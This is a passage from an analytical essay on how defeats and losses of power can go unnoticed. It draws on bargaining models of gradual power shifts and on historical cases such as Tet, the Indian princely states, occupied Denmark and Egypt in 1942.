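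Koutsoukis's argument is plausible, but the effect of the symbols is hard to separate from other causes. Japan was under military occupation and short of food, and American policy later helped its economy recover. He recognizes that critics may prefer these explanations, but replies that Japan had been combining foreign ideas with its own traditions since the nineteenth century, so the postwar changes were not simply imposed from outside. He also warns against generalizing from one surrender to another.

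Language that helps people live with a defeat can also help them deny it. When Japan surrendered in 1945, about 200,000 people of Japanese origin lived in Brazil, most of them in the state of São Paulo. The Brazilian government had shut down the Japanese-language press in 1941 and broken off relations with Japan in 1942, so many of them had no news source they could both read and trust. A large part of the community dismissed reports of the surrender as Allied propaganda.

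Shindo Renmei (roughly, "League of the Way of the Subjects"), an organization of Japanese immigrants in Brazil, insisted that Japan had won the war in the Pacific. In 1946 and early 1947 its militants killed at least 23 people and wounded about 150, mainly fellow immigrants who had accepted that Japan had lost. Some believers held out into the 1950s. Their mistake could last because growing cotton in São Paulo was the same whoever had won, so they had few occasions to discover it.

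### Defeats that people saw and the figures did not show

People can also make the opposite mistake and see a defeat where there was none. In *Failing to Win*, Johnson and Tierney distinguish two ways of judging how a war or crisis turned out. In what they call scorekeeping, people compare each side's material gains and losses. In match-fixing, their judgment depends on what they expected, striking symbolic events, and how politicians and the media present the outcome.

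The two methods can give opposite results. In May 1975, 41 American servicemen died in a botched attempt to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, yet Americans saw the operation as a triumph. Forty-three Americans died in the intervention in Somalia between 1992 and 1994. In *The Wars of Perception*, Johnson and Tierney credit the intervention with saving more than 100,000 Somalis and halving the number of refugees. But in October 1993, after a battle in Mogadishu in which Somali fighters killed American soldiers and captured a pilot, 25 percent of Americans called the intervention a success and 66 percent called it a failure. The early relief work had gone so smoothly that the public had stopped expecting casualties.

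Whether the intervention in Somalia succeeded still depends on the standard used to judge it. Oberst reproduces Carroll's list of fifteen meanings of victory, which include destroying the enemy's forces, achieving one's original aims, frustrating the enemy's aims, and simply surviving. A country can win by one of these standards and lose by another. Oberst suggests that most Americans think they won the War of 1812, although the United States achieved none of its main aims. The intervention in Somalia was a success if the aim was to save lives, but someone who judged it by whether it left a stable government could reasonably disagree.

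Johnson and Tierney's best-known example is the Tet offensive, a wave of Communist attacks on towns and cities across South Vietnam that began on January 30 and 31, 1968. They call it an unmitigated disaster for the attackers, who failed to hold a single target and lost as many as half of their 80,000 men in the first month. Yet most Americans saw it as a US failure. Before Tet, 58 percent called themselves "hawks," who wanted to step up the war, and 26 percent "doves." Two months later, doves slightly outnumbered hawks. Johnson and Tierney attribute this change to President Lyndon Johnson's earlier promises of progress, to images of events such as the fighting at the US embassy in Saigon, and to news reports that portrayed a disaster.

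In *The myths of the Tet Offensive*, Moïse agrees that the Communists lost militarily and won politically, but he disputes much of the usual account, including the idea that the fighting was soon over. It remained unusually heavy for 21 weeks, from January 28 to June 22, 1968. An average of about 780 Americans died in action each month in 1967, compared with 2,124 in February 1968 and 2,169 that May, the highest monthly total of the war.

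The Communists' losses were also less crippling than many writers claim. The American command estimated that 45,000 of the enemy had died by the end of February, but that included 14,000 people who were not combat personnel, 5,000 of them civilians. The military dead came to about 14 percent of the Communist forces in South Vietnam. The Viet Cong, the southern guerrillas, were seriously weaker by 1969, but Tet did not wipe them out.

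Moïse did not find that the American media had generally reported an American military defeat. The CBS anchor Walter Cronkite said on February 14 that the Viet Cong had suffered a military defeat. In his famously gloomy broadcast of February 27, he suggested that history might call the battle a draw.

On this account, the official picture before Tet misled the public. In August 1967 the chief of American military intelligence in Vietnam ordered that estimates of enemy combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend," because he was convinced that the enemy was getting weaker. By January 1968 the estimates put Communist forces at about 225,000, down 21 percent from their 1966 peak. Yet American combat deaths had nearly doubled from 1966 to 1967, which is hard to explain if the enemy was getting weaker. The intelligence office later admitted that its January estimate had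 been about 24,000 too low.

Tet is a weaker example of public delusion than Johnson and Tierney suggest. The Communists lost the battle, but Americans learned that the enemy could fight much longer than U.S. leaders had told them. This was a sensible reason to reconsider continuing the war.

The Communist leadership, meanwhile, failed to recognize its own defeat. On February 21, its southern command concluded that the South Vietnamese army was close to collapse and ordered more attacks. Moïse thinks this optimism turned a military defeat into a military disaster. The Communists lost many soldiers, but the continued attacks also kept American casualties high, which may have added to the Communists' political victory.

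### What keeps a loser from noticing

Modern wars rarely produce the clear endings that Coser had in mind. Oberst cites a survey by the legal scholar Quincy Wright, who found that peace treaties ended six-sevenths of the wars fought between 1900 and 1920 but none of those fought between 1945 and 1970. Oberst could find only four wars between states after 1945, including the Falklands War of 1982, that ended in a general capitulation or an unconditional surrender. Many others stopped at a ceasefire that left the dispute unresolved.

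Governments have also changed how they describe their aims. Strachan complains that Western states now fight for "security" rather than victory, which spares them from admitting defeat. In 2011 a parliamentary committee asked the British minister Oliver Letwin about his government's strategy in Afghanistan. Letwin began with the need to help Afghans stabilize their country and ended by explaining how the government had chosen a date to leave, which it could keep to whether it was winning or losing.

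Without a clear ending, people look for other signs of who is ahead, and they tend to choose ones that are easy to count. In January 1915 Sir Charles Callwell, the British director of military operations, calculated from estimated casualties that Germany could not keep its army at full strength for more than six months, but the war lasted almost four more years. A British trench newspaper later parodied this kind of calculation, concluding that only 16 Germans were left on the Western Front.

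By 1967 the US Army in Vietnam was producing 14,000 pounds of reports a day, far more than anyone could absorb. The number of enemy dead became the default measure of progress, and commanders were under pressure to inflate it. Strachan argues that even an accurate count would have been a poor guide, because the war also depended on things that were much harder to measure, so a side could kill more of the enemy every month and still be losing.

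Leaders may not want to know that they have lost, or may not want anyone else to know. In August 1958 a newspaper reported that an agency working for the Defense Department was studying when the United States should surrender after a nuclear attack. President Eisenhower was reportedly furious, and members of Congress declared that the country had never lost a war and would never surrender. The story came from Kecskemeti's book, which did not discuss an American surrender. Congress still banned spending public money to study defeat or surrender, according to Military Wiki's *Strategic surrender*. Such a ban does not make defeat less likely, and it leaves officials less prepared to recognize one.

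Generous terms can hide a loss even from people who are looking for it. In 424 BC, during the Peloponnesian War, the Spartan general Brasidas marched north to win over cities allied with Athens. He brought an army and threatened cities that refused him, but he also promised to respect their independence and not to hand them over to any local faction. Acanthus and Amphipolis were among those that gave in. Koutsoukis believes that Brasidas sincerely saw himself as a liberator, and the cities may well have preferred Sparta to Athens, but they had still opened their gates to a foreign army. After Brasidas died, the people of Amphipolis worshipped him as a hero and rewrote their city's history to make him its founder.

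## How power can shift without any step that provokes a war

A commitment problem can lead two sides to war even if they agree on exactly how strong each of them is. Suppose A is growing stronger and offers B good terms today. B would rather accept them than fight, but A could demand more next year, when it is stronger, and no court can hold A to its promise. B may therefore do better to fight now, while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

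The political scientist Levy gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first. (This reading follows the historian Fritz Fischer, and other historians dispute it.) But a declining power has no reason to fight over a change that harms it less than a war would, so it can lose a great deal through a series of such changes.

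### How large a shift has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Let WA and WB be what A and B can each secure by fighting. Let V be the value of everything they have to divide, now and in the future, and let δ be the weight they give to the next period relative to the present one. If A is the rising side, war follows when

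δWA(t+1) − WA(t) > V − [WA(t) + WB(t)].

The left side measures how much A's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is what peace saves, which is the total to be divided minus what the two parties could together secure by fighting.

The condition follows from the most A can credibly offer B. To stop B from fighting, A has to give it at least WB(t). A can hand over everything in the current period, but from the next period on A can secure WA(t+1) by force, so B won't believe a promise to take less. If what A can give now and what it can credibly promise for later add up to less than WB(t), B fights.

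Suppose two sides, A and B, have equal chances of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 of the total value by fighting. Each can then expect 0.4 from war, and peace saves 0.2. Now B learns that A's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.5 to 0.8. After the jump, A could expect 0.7 from war, so a peaceful deal would leave B with at most 0.3. B does better to fight now for 0.4, because the shift of 0.3 is larger than the 0.2 that peace saves.

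If A's chance rises by only 0.03, A can secure 0.43 afterward. That leaves up to 0.57 for B, well above the 0.4 B expects from fighting, so B has no reason to fight. Ten such steps raise A's chance to 0.8, just as the sudden jump would, but none of them meets Powell's condition.

These figures assume the future matters almost as much as the present. B fights over the sudden jump only if it values each period at more than about 86 percent of the one before. If B is less patient, it would take the whole territory from A for one period in return for not fighting, and accept the loss afterward.

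Patience also matters when the shift is slow. A patient B can look past the next step to the tenth and see that it will lose 0.3 in all. Krainin (2015) showed that slow but persistent shifts can cause a preventive war, possibly after a delay. In the example, B should fight at the outset if it values each period at more than about 98.5 percent of the one before, even if A would let it keep everything until the tenth step. If each step takes a year, a government that discounts the future by 2 percent a year would accept all ten. Meeting Powell's condition therefore guarantees war, but war can still occur when no step meets it. Small steps make war less likely because the loser must look much further ahead to see a reason to fight.

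Powell also makes the simplifying assumptions that both sides know how fast power is shifting, each acts as one person, and fighting settles the matter for good. The length of a "period" is also open to interpretation. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, explain that a shift is rapid enough to cause war only if the two sides cannot negotiate before it is complete, so a change that takes five years could be sudden for a government that needs six years to respond.

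### Giving up power one piece at a time

In the example, A grows stronger whatever B does, but often A grows stronger because of what B gives up. Territory supplies soldiers and taxes, and a party that concedes a change in the electoral rules will have fewer seats when the next change comes up. Fearon (1996) modeled this kind of dispute in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In each period, A takes some share of the territory, and B either accepts the loss or goes to war to reverse it. B's chance of winning depends on how much it held in the previous period, so each loss it accepts weakens it for the next round.

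One might expect B to refuse the first demand because it can see the rest coming. Fearon found that it never fights, provided that A can make its demands as small as it likes, neither side enjoys risk, and a small change in territory causes only a small change in the odds. A can always find a demand that leaves B indifferent between accepting and fighting. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that demand is

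cB(1 − δ)²,

where cB is the cost of war to B.

Suppose a war would harm B as much as losing the whole territory for two years, and B values each year of holding territory at 90 percent of the year before. A can then take 2 percent of the territory every year without provoking a war. Starting from an equal split, B has a fifth of the territory left after fifteen years. By then, B's expected gain from a war would only just make up for the harm, so it gives up the rest without a fight.

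If the territory had no effect on military strength, A could take 20 percent immediately but nothing after that, and B would keep 30 percent forever. When the territory does affect strength, B resists much harder at each step but still ends up with nothing. At the start, B considers the two outcomes equally good because the worst losses are far away. Anyone who cares more about the distant future than B's present rulers do would prefer the first outcome.

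Whether piecemeal concessions end in one side's elimination depends on how sharply a change in territory shifts the odds of winning a war when the two sides are about equal. If the odds shift sharply, which Fearon calls offense dominance, the side that starts out ahead eliminates the other or nearly does, because each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. If they shift only slightly (defense dominance), the two sides approach a stable and roughly equal division. The conceding side loses strength slowly while its remaining territory becomes more valuable to it, so it eventually refuses to give up more.

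Fearon's model does lead to war if a small concession sharply increases A's military strength. Gaining a river, a mountain pass or high ground such as the Golan Heights can have this effect. B might give up a few miles of land, but not if they include the ridge that protects its capital, because A cannot credibly promise to stop there. War can also occur if the territory can change hands only in large pieces. In both cases, A must prefer war to the existing division.

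Fearon found that even a tiny jump in power could cause a war between sufficiently patient states. Powell traced this result to how the model counts the losses from war, which a patient state spreads over so many years that they hardly matter. If war instead permanently destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake, the jump has to be large to cause a war. If war destroys a fifth, for example, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points. Powell thinks jumps of that size are less plausible, which makes quiet concession the more likely result.

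### Salami tactics and land grabs

Politicians used this method long before Fearon modeled it mathematically. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) describes it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to expand a state's influence without starting a major war. In a fait accompli, a state takes what it wants and leaves the other side to decide whether to fight to get it back. The paper traces the term at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted that he had beaten his rivals by inducing them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own parties, "cutting them off like slices of salami."

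The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War. An intruder could begin on a scale "too small to provoke a reaction" and then expand so gradually that the other side never faced a clear challenge. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares this with a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. The rule was clear, but the parent had not specified which movement would bring punishment.

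States have the same difficulty because, as Schelling observes, many territories are not worth a war. A threat to fight for a distant border post is harder to believe than a threat to fight for one's homeland, and may look like a bluff. An intruder that acts first also leaves its opponent to choose between accepting a small loss and starting a war over it.

Dan Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* counts 112 cases from 1918 to 2016 in which states seized territory by fait accompli, and only 13 in which one state's threats made another hand territory over. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is one of the 112. Russia occupied and annexed the peninsula without first demanding it under threat of attack, gambling that Ukraine would not go to war.

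Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, uses data on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. According to the summary in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states attempting conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Since 1945, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, but miscalculated land grabs have still caused many of the wars in that period.

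These numbers support the idea that states prefer taking small pieces of territory to making threats. They are weaker evidence about unnoticed defeats, because a government knows when foreign troops have occupied a province. The count of 13 may also be too low, since cases where a state gives way before anyone openly threatens it would be hard to include. A single land grab is a salami tactic only if more follow.

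### Why the declining side lets it happen

In these models, B understands its situation perfectly and gives way because fighting would be no better. Real governments and parties also give way for reasons the models leave out.

B may not notice that power is shifting. Russian leaders in 1904, for example, had missed a decade of improvement in the Japanese army. A state that doesn't notice the shift won't start a preventive war over it, but war can still follow, because the state may refuse to make concessions even though it has become too weak to hold out.

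Or B may see each step without knowing where the series will end. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the British official Alexander Cadogan thought this might be the first stage of an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to that conclusion. Britain and France kept making concessions. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British government became increasingly sure that it could not satisfy him. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Powell uses the case to show that better information can cause a war as well as end one. Maass likewise finds that salami tactics are more attractive to an expanding state when it can calm fears about what it will take next.

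B may also profit from each step. Suppose A's rise comes with growing trade between the two sides, which adds 0.15 to what they divide but would end if they fought. Peace now saves 0.35, so even a sudden shift of 0.3 would not make B fight. B still becomes just as weak as it would without the trade, but it has a good reason to welcome the change, as people might if they benefited from every task they handed to an AI system.

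Finally, B may be a group whose members cannot agree on when to resist. Rákosi's rivals might all have wanted to resist at some point, but each demand threatened only some of them, and the others could hope that abandoning those colleagues would satisfy him. By the time he turned on the rest, they had fewer allies.

Internal divisions can also cause a war. Like the leaders Goemans studied, a ruling faction may be more likely to keep power by fighting than by making a deal. Powell points out that its domestic rivals could in principle pay it to accept the deal, but once in office, the rivals would have no reason to keep paying.

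### Winners that will not stop

The commitment problem can also prolong a war after one side has begun to win. If the winning side offers moderate terms, the loser may accept them, rebuild its army and attack again. In his 2009 book on how wars end, Reiter argued that a government that expects its enemy to break any settlement may keep fighting for total victory, which would leave the enemy unable to attack again. The loser then cannot trade its remaining ability to fight for better terms, because that ability is what the winner fears.

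Leventoğlu and Slantchev counted 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 and found that 67 of them, or 64 percent, ended before either side had won a total military victory. Total victory therefore cannot be the usual solution to a commitment problem. If a commitment problem caused one of those 67 wars, something must have removed the problem while both sides could still fight.

In one model, the destruction caused by fighting can itself make peace possible. Two sides fight a series of battles and can negotiate before each one. If they agree to peace, either side can break the agreement with a surprise attack and gain a temporary advantage. Only the prospect of a long and destructive war would deter such an attack. But both sides know they would want to settle again soon, so neither can credibly threaten to fight for long. While they still have plenty of resources, the possible gain from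 a surprise attack outweighs the likely punishment. Fighting uses up those resources and so reduces what an attacker could win.

Let p be the chance that a battle ends with one side's collapse, and let T be the number of battles that the two sides' combined resources could support. Peace is impossible as long as

p²(T − 1) + (1 − p)^T > 1.

If p is 0.3, the sides will certainly fight as long as they have the resources for twelve or more battles. At eleven battles, peace becomes possible if both can hold out for about the same time. They may have to fight even longer, because the calculation assumes that each would carry out a threat to fight to the end. By the time they settle, both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

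Leventoğlu and Slantchev built their model around surprise attacks, so it applies less directly to a winner that fears its enemy will slowly recover. But it shows that a war over broken promises can end in a settlement between two exhausted opponents, without either learning to trust the other.

### Which shifts should be loud

In theory, a shift in power leads to open conflict when B can see a large loss coming, cannot renegotiate before it arrives, and has a military option worth using. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, examined twelve shifts among the great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argued that the declining state's military strategy mattered most. War was likely if that state planned to win by rapid maneuver, but the shift passed peacefully if it could only hope to wear its opponent down. Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter, but the argument fits the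 theory, since a long war of attrition would be more destructive and so leave more to gain from peace.

Open conflict can occur even when power is not shifting. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war," even though he apparently believed that deterrence would work. In Powell's terms, a state may attack because maintaining the status quo year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat.

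Power should shift without provoking a war when A can control the pace and divide the shift into small steps, especially if B discounts the future or gains something along the way. This is less certain when no one can control A's growth, because A then cannot slow down to keep B from fighting. A gradual shift may also turn violent late, when the next concession would include something like Fearon's mountain pass.

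The size of a step does not reliably predict how much resistance it will meet. In Fearon's model, when the stakes come in fixed pieces, war occurs at moderate imbalances of power and peace at extreme ones, because a side that is far behind would almost certainly lose and so gives way. If small steps take A past the point where B would fight, A can then take everything that remains in one large step without B resisting.

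## Rulers who kept their titles after losing power

A stronger party that could depose a weaker ruler often leaves him on the throne. A government that annexes a country has to find officials, collect taxes and put down revolts, and a ruler whose subjects already obey him can do much of that work more cheaply. He keeps his formal authority, his palace and much of his income, so his subjects may see little change.

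The main functions of government (the army, revenue, foreign relations, the choice of ministers and the succession to the throne) rarely change hands at the same time, so tracking each one separately can show what such a ruler has lost. The clearest evidence comes from a test of control, an occasion when the nominal ruler wants something the other side opposes and the outcome is visible.

### The revenues of Bengal

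The English East India Company, a trading company with its own army, defeated the nawab (governor) of Bengal in 1757 and an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, in 1764. The nawabs had long ruled Bengal more or less independently, but in law they governed on the emperor's behalf. In August 1765 the emperor formally appointed the Company as his tax official for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, granting it the *diwani*, the right to collect their revenues, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year.

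The nawab stayed in office, responsible for criminal justice and public order, and lived on an allowance from the Company. Indian officials continued to collect the taxes until 1772 under a deputy acceptable to the Company. In 1767 Robert Clive, who had negotiated the grant, told his colleagues that the nawab had only the name and shadow of authority, but that they had to appear to respect it. He expected other European powers to object if the Company openly ruled Bengal.

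Revenue was the kind of concession Fearon modeled, because it paid for soldiers who made the Company's next demand harder to refuse. The outward forms of Mughal rule lasted much longer. The Company struck coins in Shah Alam's name until 1835, 29 years after his death, and a Mughal emperor held court in Delhi until the rebellion of 1857.

### Advice from the Resident

In 1798 the Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in south-central India, signed a subsidiary alliance with the East India Company. Under such a treaty, a ruler paid for Company troops stationed in his territory and gave up the right to deal with other powers on his own, and the Company promised to protect him. The Nizam also had to dismiss a corps of soldiers under French officers. He had good reason to agree, because his Maratha neighbors had beaten him badly three years earlier. The treaty made him safer from them but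 less able to resist the Company. In 1800 he gave up territory to cover the cost of the troops.

The East India Company kept a Resident, an envoy who lived there permanently, at each allied court. In *Indirect Rule in the British Empire*, the historian Michael Fisher describes how a single Resident could control a state through "advice" to its ruler. An envoy could become a supervisor without changing his title, so nobody had to announce the change. Later officials who wanted to extend the empire without the costs of annexation took the Indian states as their model. Fisher's book *Indirect Rule in India* (1991) follows the system up to the 1850s and studies the Residents, their Indian staff and the rulers.

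An attentive courtier might have noticed from court ceremony that a ruler was losing power long before anyone tested that power. In *The Resident in Court Ritual, 1764–1858*, Fisher argues that formal meetings between rulers and Residents reflected the changing balance of power and helped to change it. Residents brought new symbols into these meetings, which affected how onlookers thought and acted.

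Callie Wilkinson used the Residents' correspondence to study seven courts between 1798 and 1818. She found that the alliances were hard for the Company to justify and put into practice, according to *Empire of Influence*, a review of her book in the Asian Review of Books.

Hyderabad shows how quickly practice could depart from a treaty. The Indian States Committee (1929), a British inquiry led by Sir Harcourt Butler, quoted a clause from the treaty of 1800 in which the East India Company declared that it had "no manner of concern" with the Nizam's children, relations, subjects or servants, over whom he had absolute authority. By 1804 the British had successfully pressed the Nizam to appoint a particular chief minister. They intervened again in 1815, when his sons violently resisted his orders. By 1820, after misrule had driven people off the land, British officers were supervising the administration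 of his districts, even though the treaty still contained the clause.

In the 1840s and 1850s the British annexed several Indian states whose rulers died without an heir the British would accept. In 1862, after the Crown had taken over from the East India Company, the British promised to preserve the princely families and recognized the rulers' power to adopt heirs. But they also held that no succession in Hyderabad was valid unless the British monarch recognized it.

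Other princes discovered their loss of power more abruptly. In the 1870s the ruler of Baroda protested that the British had no right to appoint a commission to investigate his government. The Viceroy, who governed India for the Crown, replied that British troops kept the ruler in power and that a Viceroy could not use them "to protect any one in a course of wrong-doing." The British deposed the ruler in 1875, using their protection of him as the justification.

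In Manipur in 1891, a senior British official arrived to settle a dispute over the throne, and local leaders had him and four officers beheaded. At the leaders' trial, defense counsel argued that Manipur was an independent state. The Government of India answered that international law did not apply to its relations with the Indian states, and that resisting its orders was rebellion.

### The Nizam claims equality

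By the 1920s the Nizam ruled 12.5 million people and had a revenue of about £5 million a year. In March 1925 the minister Earl Winterton told the British Parliament that rulers like the Nizam generally had "full liberty" in choosing ministers and in other purely internal matters (Hansard, 1925).

The Nizam wanted to recover Berar, a cotton-growing region that his predecessors had handed over to the British in 1853 to pay for troops and leased to them permanently in 1902. In September 1925 he wrote to the Viceroy, Lord Reading, that the Nizams had been as independent inside Hyderabad as the British were in British India, except in foreign affairs. He argued that Berar was therefore a dispute between two equal governments, and asked for a commission to examine it.

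The committee later printed Reading's reply of March 27, 1926 in full. Reading refused the commission and rejected the claim behind it. He wrote that no Indian ruler could justifiably claim to negotiate with the British government "on an equal footing." British supremacy, he said, existed independently of the treaties and did not rest on them alone. According to Reading, the British decided every dispute between two states or between a state and themselves, and a court of arbitration could only advise them. The Nizam's title of "Faithful Ally" made no difference. Reading said he was spelling this out because silence might later look like agreement.

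The letter put in writing what British officials had assumed since at least 1804, and it took away no power that the Nizam had been using. It does not prove that he had been deceived about his position, because a ruler who wants territory back may claim equality as a bargaining move without believing it. The facts were also openly reported. That August the Evening Star's *Scandal in India* (1926) told readers in New Zealand that the Nizam received a 21-gun salute and that the British could dethrone an Indian ruler for misrule.

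In 1927 a group of princes asked for an inquiry into their relationship with the British, which led to Butler's committee. Their lawyers, led by Sir Leslie Scott, argued that the states had begun as independent countries and kept every power they had not agreed to give up. They held that "paramountcy," the usual word for British supremacy, was just a name for the powers the states had ceded. If it were a source of new powers, they said, only British discretion would limit British interference.

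The committee disagreed with the lawyers. It held that British authority also rested on long usage and on what the princes had tolerated, and it concluded that nobody could define paramountcy exactly. In this report's terms, the lawyers made a strong case about formal authority, while the committee described de facto control. A senior official had already conceded in 1919 that the British had sometimes extended their powers without seeking the rulers' consent.

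The princes were also badly prepared to defend their rights, and had no case ready when the committee reached Delhi in January 1928. Many states had no properly arranged archives, so their rulers had to search for a long time to find out what they could claim. Hyderabad, Mysore and several other important states refused to let Scott speak for them.

### Denmark's government under occupation

Denmark lost control of its defense on the morning of April 9, 1940, when German troops invaded and the government gave up within hours. According to the National Museum of Denmark's *German occupation (1940-1945)*, the government judged German superiority too great to justify further resistance and feared the bombing of Danish cities. Its decision fits the bargaining model closely, since Denmark still had an army and had used very little of it.

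In return, Denmark kept its king, cabinet, parliament and courts, and Germany still officially recognized it as an independent neutral state. The Danes knew that a foreign army had occupied their country, but they could not easily tell how much their own government still decided.

Aarhus University's *The occupation, 1940–1945* describes a series of concessions by the Danish government. In July 1940, after Germany had defeated France, the government brought in ministers from outside the parties and appointed a foreign minister, Erik Scavenius, who called for active collaboration with Germany. In 1941 it approved a volunteer corps to fight the Soviet Union and, at Germany's request, banned the Communist Party. The police arrested many more Communists than the Germans had asked for, including two members of parliament. That November Denmark joined Germany's anti-Communist alliance. In 1942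 Scavenius became prime minister at Germany's request.

Denmark held a parliamentary election in March 1943. The governing parties won more than 93 percent of the vote, and the Danish Nazis won about 2 percent. Turnout was 89.5 percent, the highest in any Danish parliamentary election. Aarhus University interprets the result as support for the policy of cooperation, whereas *1943 Danish Folketing election*, an encyclopedia article, calls it a demonstration against the occupation. Both may be right, because people who approved of the cabinet and people who hated the Germans had reason to vote for the same parties. The election could not show who controlled Denmark, since no result would have removed the German army.

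That summer, strikes and street fighting spread through Danish towns after news of German defeats abroad. On August 28 the Germans presented an ultimatum. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, its demands included a ban on strikes, a curfew, German censorship, summary courts and the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused, and on August 29 it ceased to function. The Germans then declared a state of emergency and imposed the curfew, the ban on strikes and the death penalty themselves.

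According to the Royal Danish Library's *The August Uprising 1943*, the emergency ended after six weeks, but the government, parliament and king did not return to their duties. The civil servants heading each ministry carried on under orders from Werner Best, the chief German official in Denmark.

The refusal showed that the cabinet could not overrule the Germans, but it had held some power before then. The Canadian Museum of History's *The Second World War and the German Occupation* notes that the cabinet had refused to pass anti-Jewish laws. Tikvah's *Denmark*, an account of how the country's Jews survived, adds that the Germans never proposed registering Jews because they expected the government to say no. A list of German demands and Danish answers would miss this part of the cabinet's power, because it would leave out the demands the Germans had learned not to make.

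Germany had reason to be careful in Denmark, because it bought large amounts of Danish food and needed few troops while the country was quiet. This gave the Danes leverage, since they could withhold food or force Germany to send more troops. In October 1943, about a month after the government stopped working, German police tried to arrest the country's Jews. More than 7,000 escaped to Sweden, and the Germans caught 485. The timing suggests that the cabinet had given Jews some protection, although German rule was also becoming harsher in other ways.

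### Egypt and the tanks at the palace

Egypt lost control of its finances before it lost control of its army. Its ruler, the khedive Ismail, governed on behalf of the Ottoman sultan and had borrowed heavily in Europe. When he could not pay in 1876, his creditors' governments secured a commission to manage the debt and put a British and a French controller in charge of revenue and spending. Ismail resisted, and in 1879 the sultan deposed him under European pressure.

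In 1882 an army movement under Colonel Ahmad Urabi challenged foreign influence and the rule of Ismail's son, Tawfiq. British troops defeated Urabi and occupied the country, officially to restore Tawfiq's authority. The British had Tawfiq disband the Egyptian army and built a smaller one under a British commander. Egypt remained an Ottoman province with its own ruler and ministers, and British governments said repeatedly that they would soon leave. Britain's representative in Cairo, Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, had only the title of consul-general.

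Early disputes tested British control of Egypt. In January 1884 the British government decided that Egyptian ministers had to follow its advice on important questions or leave office, and the prime minister resigned over an order to abandon Sudan. In 1893 a new khedive, the eighteen-year-old Abbas II, chose a prime minister without consulting Cromer, and Cromer forced him to drop his choice within days. In 1914 the British also took over the succession, deposing Abbas and putting his uncle on the throne.

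In 1922 Britain declared Egypt independent but reserved four subjects for itself, including defense and imperial communications. A 1936 treaty limited the number of British troops in peacetime. As war approached in 1939, Time's *Exodus* called Egypt "theoretically free" and reported that about 8,000 soldiers of the Indian Army had just arrived to strengthen the garrisons.

In early 1942, as German and Italian forces advanced in Libya, Egypt's prime minister, Husayn Sirri, decided to resign. Alexander Kirk, the American minister in Cairo, heard of it in confidence and telegraphed Washington. His message, *The Minister in Egypt (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, says that Sirri had told the British embassy of his decision and had mentioned demonstrations at which students cheered the German general Erwin Rommel. Kirk was waiting to see what the British ambassador would do.

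The ambassador, Sir Miles Lampson, wanted King Farouk to appoint Mustafa al-Nahhas, who led the Wafd, the most popular nationalist party. The king proposed a coalition, but Nahhas refused to join one. Around noon on February 4, Lampson gave the king until six o'clock to appoint him. A British lawyer who had drafted King Edward VIII's abdication in 1936 prepared another for Farouk.

At about nine that evening Lampson drove to Abdeen Palace with tanks and the commander of British troops in Egypt. *The British get their way on 4 February 1941 in Egypt* (2018), a blog post whose title gives the wrong year, describes British officer cadets parading outside while the Egyptian royal guard presented arms to them. Lampson left after about fifteen minutes, and the king asked Nahhas to form a government. Nahhas accepted, and wrote to Lampson that neither the treaty nor Egypt's sovereignty allowed the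 British to force political changes on the country.

The official documents showed a king appointing a popular politician and a prime minister defending national independence. Kirk, who saw more than the documents, observed in a 1943 telegram that the British might think of their actions as resting on the rights of an "Occupying Power," although they had declared Egypt independent two decades earlier.

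Lampson got the government he wanted, but everyone in Cairo could now see how weak the king was, and the Wafd had taken office with the backing of British tanks. Many Egyptian army officers felt humiliated, including some who overthrew Farouk ten years later. An overlord who values a ruler's prestige therefore has a reason to avoid testing the ruler's power openly. This makes such tests rarer, so it is harder to see who actually holds power.

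### The western Roman Empire in 476

Western Roman emperors had been losing power for decades by 476, when the general Odoacer deposed the young emperor Romulus Augustulus. Schoolbooks often date the end of the western empire to that year. In 439 the Vandals had captured Carthage and the richest provinces of North Africa, which deprived the government of taxes it needed for its army. With fewer soldiers, it was less able to stop other groups from taking more of its land and revenue.

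Generals also came to choose the emperors. *A.D. 476* (Croke, 1983) traces how the general Ricimer helped install and remove one ruler after another from 456 to 472. After the emperor Severus died in November 465, the West had no emperor of its own for seventeen months. By the time Odoacer removed Romulus, people had seen several such gaps and could reasonably expect this one to end too.

Julius Nepos, whom Romulus's father had driven out of Italy in 475, still claimed the throne from Dalmatia, across the Adriatic. The eastern emperor, Zeno, recognized him, and Odoacer struck coins in his name until Nepos died in 480. In Rome the Senate kept meeting and gained influence under Odoacer, so senators had little reason to regret the change.

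Croke argues that only later writers treated 476 as a turning point. The earliest definite statement that the western empire ended that year is in Marcellinus's chronicle, written in Constantinople around 518. Croke thinks a lost eastern history may have made the same point up to fifteen years earlier. Even with hindsight, Byzantine chroniclers did not agree on the date. Marcellinus also wrote that the western realm fell with the death of the general Aetius in 454, and Theophanes thought that the West had no emperor in practice after 465.

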